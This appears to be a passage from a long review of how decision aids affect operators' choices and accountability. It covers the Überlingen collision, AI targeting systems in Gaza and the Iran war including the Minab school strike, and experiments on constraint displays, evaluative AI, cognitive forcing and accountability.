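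The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then clarified its procedures. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

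The main reason for this rule is that when both aircraft have TCAS, the systems exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who disobeys may fly into the path of a crew who are obeying. Status displays alone could not solve the problem, because both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and their heights gave neither crew a reason to prefer one direction. If each crew had chosen at random, they would have made the same choice half of the time.

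The Überlingen accident is the best evidence for command displays in an emergency. Seconds mattered, and everyone agreed on the aim. TCAS had more recent information about the aircraft's heights than the controller did, and it was far more reliable than the aids tested in most experiments. The accident supports the advice of Bragg and colleagues to use commands in such emergencies.

Commands can still be badly designed. TCAS can reverse its instructions if one crew does not comply, but the version installed here could not do so because the aircraft stayed too close in height. Engineers later changed the software to reverse in such cases. They also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by manoeuvring in the wrong direction.

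In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller, whom he blamed for it. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company responsible for the airspace, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, which shows that accountability can extend beyond the person closest to the event to those who organised the work.

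### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Much of the evidence about AI systems in war comes from unnamed sources and from the militaries that use them, whereas aviation investigators publish their findings. In November 2023, the Israeli military described a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that uses AI to recommend targets. It said the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Based on this description, Habsora is a command display, or close to one, although the description does not include what analysts see on the screen.

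A second system, Lavender, is more disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about one in ten identifications was wrong. If both figures were correct, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

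The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the requirements of international law.

A rating and a database entry are both statuses in form. The officers' account differs from the military's mainly in how the output was then used. The officers said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring analysts to examine the underlying evidence. If so, the army's policy turned the rating into a command, as a hospital does when it tells staff to call the emergency team for any score above 20 per cent. If the military is right, analysts treated the output as one piece of evidence among many. A picture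 of the screen would not settle the disagreement, because it would not show what the army told analysts to do with the output.

Twenty seconds is too short to check the intelligence behind a target, but the analyst might have been doing only one stage of a longer review. The officers' accounts suggest that the 20-second check was often the only one before a strike, while the military's account implies that it wasn't.

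### Maven and the war with Iran

US forces used AI more openly in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main system was Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, for instance by fuel and munitions. It also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents.

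Maven supports several stages of a decision. Summarizing documents is information analysis, and suggesting a target or weapon is action selection. Reports differ on Claude's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

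Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in the region, said that they used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. According to the summary in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, he insisted that humans approved the strike on a school in Minab. His account answers the charge that a machine launched an attack by itself, but it does not establish how much the people who approved targets could check.

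US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams worked at once and planners had prepared some targets long before. But Albergotti reports that Maven can cut planning from hours or days to minutes. If commanders use the time saved to strike more targets, reviewers may have the same amount of time for each one as before, or less.

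Members of Congress heard this concern on 16 September 2026 at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing in Washington. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none representing the military. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses thought human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

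Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight if AI produces targets at machine speed, so they should redesign it. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful attack might still divide an alliance or lose the support of local people. A system that ranks targets has to assume something about their value, so it may affect the policy adviser's judgement as well as the legal adviser's. This is the problem of hidden values that Zeiser describes, though the stakes are higher than in hiring.

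### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A letter to the Pentagon released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) gives the reported toll as at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a barrier went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to preliminary findings that The New York Times described in March 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as a military target when it passed the information to US Central Command, whose officers used it to create the coordinates. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught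 the mistake.

The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. The military has an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

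These reports describe a false status in a database. They do not establish that Maven suggested the school as a target, or that anyone saw such a suggestion on a screen. Officials told The New York Times that the investigators had considered AI as a cause and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They said the base would have been on a list of targets the military had compiled over decades, and that AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets.

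A later account gives AI a larger but still indirect role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that quoted officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several failures, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts, although the headline blames only AI. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

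If that is right, the mistake resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's experiment, where students missed events that their aid did not flag. It could happen even if Maven never recommended the target, because people may take the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something has checked. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed, so such a check was possible, though staff may not have been entitled to expect one.

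Showing status information instead of recommendations would have done little about the false label, because a status display drawing on the same database would have shown a military building. A display that gave the date of the last check, or placed the 2019 note beside the label, might have prompted someone to look again. Even then, the warning would help only if people acted on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

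Critics argue that the military could have prevented the failure with or without AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, arguing that the failure was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended an unlawful attack or knowingly accepted the risk of one. A piece in Lawfare argues that the problem lies in the Pentagon's practices rather than in whether it used AI.

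President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he would accept the investigation's result. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the military delayed their release to examine further the failures, which went back years and involved several layers. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. By late September, the full report was still unpublished. With so many agencies involved, it may be hard to say who is accountable.

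### What cases can and cannot establish

Trained crews have misread a status display, followed a wrong classification and disobeyed a correct command, each time with fatal results. These cases show that such errors are possible, but not how often they happen, because investigators look at the decisions that ended in disaster. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war while some 60 Patriot units were deployed. Friendly aircraft may therefore have come into view of a Patriot unit millions of times, so even a very rare fault could cause several deaths. Nobody has published a count of how many wrong classifications Patriot crews rejected.

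Comparing many strikes helps show how software affects civilian harm only if little else changed. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased according to the investigation's title. But the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. More strikes under looser rules could harm more civilians whatever software the analysts used.

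Comparable errors have happened without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Investigators reportedly found something similar in Minab 27 years later. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, authorised an attack that no computer had recommended. It wounded two Rangers, and he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his own. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

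Claims about what another display would have done are harder to support. Showing the rate of altitude change might have saved Flight 655, or the Vincennes crew might have misread that too. Researchers would need records of ordinary decisions as well as disasters to estimate the effect, including cases where operators overrode the aid or followed bad advice without harm. Airlines can come close, because flight recorders capture resolution advisories and how pilots respond to them. The public has no comparable records for Patriot, Lavender or Maven.

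## Tests of displays that inform without commanding

Unlike accident investigators, researchers with a simulator can give different displays to pilots who face the same problem. They have used simulators, online experiments and interviews to test displays that help operators decide without telling them what to do.

### Showing the limits instead of a route

A constraint-based display shows which actions are safe and leaves the operator to choose among them, much like the drone aid that greyed out unsafe actions but left several to pick from. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared this kind of display with a suggested route. Eight pilots flew a simulator at Delft University of Technology between waypoints, trying to avoid bad weather and keep the route short. Each pilot used three displays:

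- The baseline display was a map of the helicopter, the waypoints and the weather.
- The advisory display added the shortest safe route with no more than one turn.
- The constraint-based display instead added a highlighted area containing every safe turning point, and a set of ellipses that showed how much distance each turning point would add.

The ellipses work because every point on an ellipse has the same total distance to two fixed points, here the helicopter and the waypoint. A turn on the first ellipse adds one kilometre to the direct route, a turn on the second adds two, and so on. To choose a turning point, the pilot aims the helicopter's nose at it and holds down a button.

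The researchers then created situations that the software could not handle. On one course, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather, but it needed two turns, so the software did not evaluate it. On the other, new weather appeared on the map but not in the software's calculations. The suggested route ran through the new weather, and the constraint-based display highlighted some unsafe turning points as safe.

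Pilots met 16 of these situations with each display. They chose the best route in 14 with the baseline display, 14 with the constraint-based display and six with the advisory display. The largest difference was at the gap, which all eight pilots used with the baseline display, seven with the constraint-based display and two with the advisory display. No pilot followed a suggestion into bad weather, so the main effect of the advisory display was that pilots flew farther and used more fuel.

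In the icing experiment, commands named an action and left out the diagnosis, so the results could not show which of the two did harm. The Delft pilots with a suggested route could still see everything on the baseline map, so adding a suggestion was enough to make their decisions worse. When new weather appeared, half of them still went round it on the side the display had suggested, although they knew the suggested route was wrong.

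The experiment is stronger evidence against suggestions than for constraint-based displays, which did no better than a plain map. It also concentrated on situations where the software failed. On the course without new weather, pilots using the advisory display never wrongly expected their fuel to last to the end. They made that mistake four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one.

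Pilots liked the advisory display most, even when its advice was obviously wrong. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays, but some found the constraint-based display hard to learn, and one complained of having to "calculate and do too much". More training might have helped. Friesen and colleagues did not measure how long pilots took to decide.

### Helping before a decision is due

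Continuous support gives operators information during routine work, so that they already understand the situation when they have to decide. *Beyond Recommendations* tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when they could not continue to their destination.

A tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each. With continuous support, pilots could consult the table throughout the flight, and it highlighted possible problems in yellow or red. In an emergency, they selected what had gone wrong and the highlights changed to match. For example, a crosswind that is harmless with two engines may be dangerous with one. This version never recommended an airport. Eight pilots used it, and eight used each of the other three versions:

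| Version | Normal flight | Emergency | Time saved after an engine failure, compared with the plain table | Pilots who over-relied on the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Table only | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 85 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlights | Adjusted highlights | 99 seconds | 4 of 8 |
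| Both | Highlights | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 119 seconds | 3 of 8 |

The last column comes from a scenario in which Hamburg airport had closed. The aid's top recommendation was Hanover, but other flights to Hamburg would divert there too, and the aid did not consider traffic. The researchers counted pilots as over-relying if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. They had told pilots that the aid considered only what was in the table, but six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone still made this mistake, significantly more than with the plain table. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the plain table, and the groups are too small to show that continuous support is safer than recommendations.

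The highlights may have caused some of these mistakes. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet and the table marked this in red. Pilots thought the runway was acceptable, yet many found the red hard to ignore, and one said he looked at Hanover because of it. The highlight only described the runway, but it worked partly as a recommendation to go elsewhere.

After the engine failure, pilots decided fastest with continuous support combined with recommendations, although the three aids did not differ significantly. In another scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a borderline result (p = 0.073). Several pilots with the combination had already picked Casablanca for an urgent case, so they only had to confirm their plan when the aid recommended it. Pilots with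 recommendations alone more often started from the recommendation and then had to check it. In the Hamburg scenario, which was not urgent, decision times did not differ significantly.

Preparation helps only if the situation stays roughly the same. After the engine failed, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failure, and by then the aircraft had moved. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared for an urgent landing they did not need to make.

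Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All accepted the highlights, and one said of continuous support, "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". But for 30 of the 32 pilots, the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the plain table provided. The researchers did not measure workload. Each pilot also worked alone, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover.

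### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative aid may rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend a choice. The user picks an option to consider, and the aid shows the evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer that shows the user which features of an image support or count against each possible diagnosis.

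Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, x, the aid calculated how strongly it supported a price range, h:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 15 per cent of other houses. Very good construction is four times as likely in a high-priced house, so its weight is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. A positive weight supports the price range, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the feature makes no difference. If the price ranges are equally likely initially, the aid predicts the one with the highest total weight. Someone who sees all the evidence can therefore often work out what the aid would have recommended,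 but only by comparing the options.

One group saw the aid's prediction with the evidence for it, and another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The aid was wrong about half of the houses.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
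|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the aid when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between how confident people were and whether they were right. The evaluative AI group scored significantly better than both other groups and took about as long. However, half of the aid's predictions were wrong, which favours a design that makes people less likely to agree with it. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they were 21 percentage points less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong but 7 points less likely to follow it when it was right. If those rates stayed the same, recommendations would lead to more correct answers once the aid was right more than about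 76 per cent of the time:

7 × 0.76 ≈ 21 × 0.24

The real threshold may be lower, because people who reject a wrong prediction do not always choose the right price instead.

Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Later tests were less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate how likely four individuals were to earn more than the median income. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to press separate buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income. Their decisions were not significantly better, and they engaged little with the evidence. Le and colleagues had shown some evidence by default, so the benefit may disappear when people have to request the evidence.

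People may pay more attention to evidence they have selected themselves. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) tested an assistant that summarised users' own notes on two options, then asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, those with the assistant chose more accurately and felt more confident, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would help.

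Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The extra time was much greater than Le and colleagues had found.

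Recommendations did change how much evidence people wanted before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold with the criterion c from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the proportion of real themes that someone accepts, F is the proportion of false themes they accept, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations. Someone who accepts 50 per cent of real themes and 10 per cent of false ones has a c of 0.64. If these figures rise to 60 and 15 per cent, the person tells real themes from false ones about as well as before, but c falls to 0.39 because they now say yes on weaker evidence.

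A recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no aid. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. The difference between these two groups could also be due to chance. A lower threshold is not always worse, because people without an aid were cautious, and recommendations made them miss fewer real themes as well as accept more false ones. But in a criminal investigation, where saying yes could mean accusing an innocent person, a lower threshold could do serious harm even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

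### Cues in complex medical decisions

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, often have several reasonable options and no clearly correct one. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how separate pieces of AI information affect these decisions. They observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they planned treatment for four patients, three with AI information and one without.

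The researchers called each piece of information a reasoning cue. One cue showed what was unusual about a patient. Others gave a risk score or showed what doctors had done for the 100 most similar patients. In some versions, doctors could select a treatment and see whether similar patients who received it had fared differently. One version simply recommended a treatment.

A small comparison suggests that a display can influence physicians' choices just by mentioning a treatment. One patient had received a lot of fluid, and every AI version for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these versions, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those decided to give them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

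Other cues prompted physicians to investigate. For a patient with a history of heart valve disease, one version highlighted that history as unusual. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked for further signs of heart trouble and decided the problem had resolved. They concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, although the AI's own data supported giving less. Physicians also reconsidered plans that few other doctors had chosen, and felt reassured if their plan was common.

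The physicians Sivaraman and colleagues studied mostly wanted help with decisions where practice varies, such as how much fluid to give, and saw little use for it where guidelines already settle the decision. They preferred concrete data from similar patients to broad recommendations, and some wanted to form their own impression first. The study did not measure accuracy, speed or workload, so these reactions do not show which cues improve treatment.

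*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports early results for a comparable tool, which lets clinicians inspect the data behind its risk prediction. Eight clinicians were right in 72.5 per cent of cases with the tool and 62.5 per cent without it. Accuracy rose among the five senior clinicians and fell among the three junior ones, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

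### Adding explanations to a recommendation

Explaining a recommendation does not always stop people from following it when it is wrong. In Le and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an aid's prediction of a house's price range, along with the evidence for it, followed wrong predictions 74 per cent of the time. Many used the features of the house to check the aid, but they could not see when another price range had almost as much support.

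Benk and Miller's results suggest that explanations can strengthen the effect of a recommendation. A recommendation alone lowered people's threshold for saying yes by 0.19, while one with an explanation and cues about the aid's uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Letting people explore alternatives alongside the recommendation did not restore their usual threshold.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested adding a language model's written analysis to an AI's predictions about people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed right or wrong advice, whether they read it all at once or in sequence. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested showing people the intermediate steps behind an AI's answer, and they relied on the AI more, including when they should not have. Making them work through the steps reduced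 this overreliance but led them to reject more good advice.

Part of the difficulty may be that explanations often don't cover what operators want to know. In *Beyond Recommendations*, only three pilots wondered why the aid recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the flight time included the approach. Explaining what an aid has left out might be more useful than justifying its choice. However, pilots were told in advance that the aid considered only what was in the table, and most of those with recommendations alone still overlooked the traffic at Hanover.

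### Whether better decisions mean more accountability

The main tests of these designs measured decisions, time, workload or preferences. Friesen, Le, Benk, Kornowicz, Sivaraman and their colleagues did not measure how responsible operators felt or ask outsiders whom they would blame, and neither did *Beyond Recommendations*. This fits a wider pattern in research on clinical aids, which *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises for mostly measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance.

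Better decisions can't replace those missing measurements. Salatino's first experiment measured both decisions and feelings of responsibility, and cadets chose best but felt least responsible when they were given a recommendation. A constraint-based display could lead to better decisions than a suggested route without making pilots feel more responsible. The pilot who felt that he was using the system comes closest to describing a sense of control, but he was talking about his experience of the tool, not about answering for the result.

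*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that potential patients trusted a medical decision less if an AI had suggested a preliminary diagnosis to the doctor than if it had only provided analyses or images. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. However, trust in a decision is different from blame after it goes wrong, and a suggested diagnosis is still a status rather than a command.

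These designs could also make it easier to hold operators to account. Kornowicz's software recorded when people opened the evidence for and against an option. In a hospital, a similar record could show whether a radiologist who always agrees with an aid has opened the contrary evidence. But it could also make it easier to blame a radiologist who had no time to open the evidence, and draw attention away from the hospital that set the workload.

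## Tests of making operators decide first or justify themselves

Designers can change what operators have to do instead of what they see. A designer can require an operator to record a judgement before the aid gives its advice, to ask for the advice before seeing it, or to explain the decision afterwards. These requirements might make operators think harder, and can also leave a record of who decided what.

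### Expecting to explain a decision

Nearly all the students who used Skitka's imperfect aid followed at least one of its wrong directives. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more of them (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (a correlation of 0.44). This fits Cummings's theory, but the students answered after the task, so those who had relied on the aid most may only have been describing what they had done.

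Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published that experiment in 1999, and in 2000 they reported another that tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students did a similar flying task with an imperfect aid. Some did not expect to justify their performance, while others expected to justify their overall performance, their accuracy, their response speed or their tracking of the moving target. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. The researchers did not find the same benefit for speed or tracking, perhaps because checking a gauge takes time and attention away from both. Holding radiologists accountable for how many scans they read an hour would likewise discourage checking.

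Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, where making some pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so answering to a researcher as well may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

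Two smaller experiments suggest that accountability changes how people work with automation, though not always for the better. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a combat identification task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not in the combined score.

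Reminding people to check seems to do less than making them answer for the result. In another of Skitka's experiments, 96 crews of one or two students did the flying task with an aid that gave six wrong directives. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. It made no difference, and neither did having a second crew member. Training had some effect:

| What the experimenter told the crew | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
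|---|---|
| They could verify directives | 3.84 |
| They must verify directives | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and people tend to over-rely on aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Skitka concludes that explaining the errors to crews worked and that telling them to verify did not. The explanation clearly did better than the usual training. But there were only about 32 crews in each group and their results varied a lot, so the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance. No form of training reduced errors of omission. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases in a medical task.

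Reminding operators of a rule may achieve little because they often know it already. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had heard beforehand about five other signs of an engine fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one.

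### When accountability improves thinking

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why accountability makes some people think harder and others defend themselves. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their views to a liberal, to a conservative or to someone whose opinions they did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

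People who knew the listener's opinions moved their stated position towards them. People who did not know those opinions, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways. On capital punishment, for example, they might weigh the need to deter murder against the risk of executing an innocent person. People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

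Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when people respect the audience, do not know its views and do not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. According to Wilkins, Lerner and Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), concluded that the benefits are greatest when people learn, before deciding, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. Wilkins adds that these conditions are unlikely in many real settings, where people answer to managers or voters.

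If a hospital has just bought an expensive aid and praises the staff who use it, a radiologist there can probably guess that the hospital prefers decisions that agree with the aid. Expecting to explain each decision could then make the radiologist follow the aid more, so decisions might get worse even though accountability had increased.

The effects of accountability also depend on what people must answer for. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, compare process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a conclusion, with outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it was right. They were writing about intelligence analysts, but the same choice arises with decision aids. Outcome accountability punishes people for bad luck and encourages them to avoid blame by going along with the consensus or to manipulate results. For example,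 when managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Process accountability can become a ritual in which staff put their effort into looking rigorous.

Accountability can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes, as recommendations did in Benk and Miller's experiment. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a forecaster who fears missing a country's nuclear weapons programme will raise more false alarms without being any better at recognising a real programme. Similarly, an operator who has to explain only overrides may override less often, whether or not the aid is right.

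### Deciding before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, intuitive thinking and makes a person analyse the problem. The idea is older than its use with AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, and gives examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and making doctors consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

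Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with an AI aid on 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. The researchers tried three forcing designs:

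- People gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Other participants saw the advice and reasons immediately or had no AI. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were:

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
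|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, the share of right answers fell from about 72 per cent to 67 per cent. At these rates, forcing would lose more right answers than it gained once the AI was right more than about 80 per cent of the time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

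The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not significantly harder to use, less trustworthy or less appealing. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their evidence is largely a correlation in which people who did better when the AI was wrong trusted and liked it less. Those people may simply have thought worse of the AI because they noticed its mistakes. The main measures did not include decision time, although the waiting design added half a minute to every meal.

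Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing mainly helps people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, they improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient. The others went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

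Later results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. The designs were least effective for people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy from 90 per cent in the first block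 of ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero in the last block.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Nothing in the results suggests that deciding first helped. In the last block, those who decided first got 52 per cent right and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent, but with 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

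The answers that participants gave before seeing the AI's advice were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so their ability to hear murmurs had not declined. But the participants became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Some then gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable.

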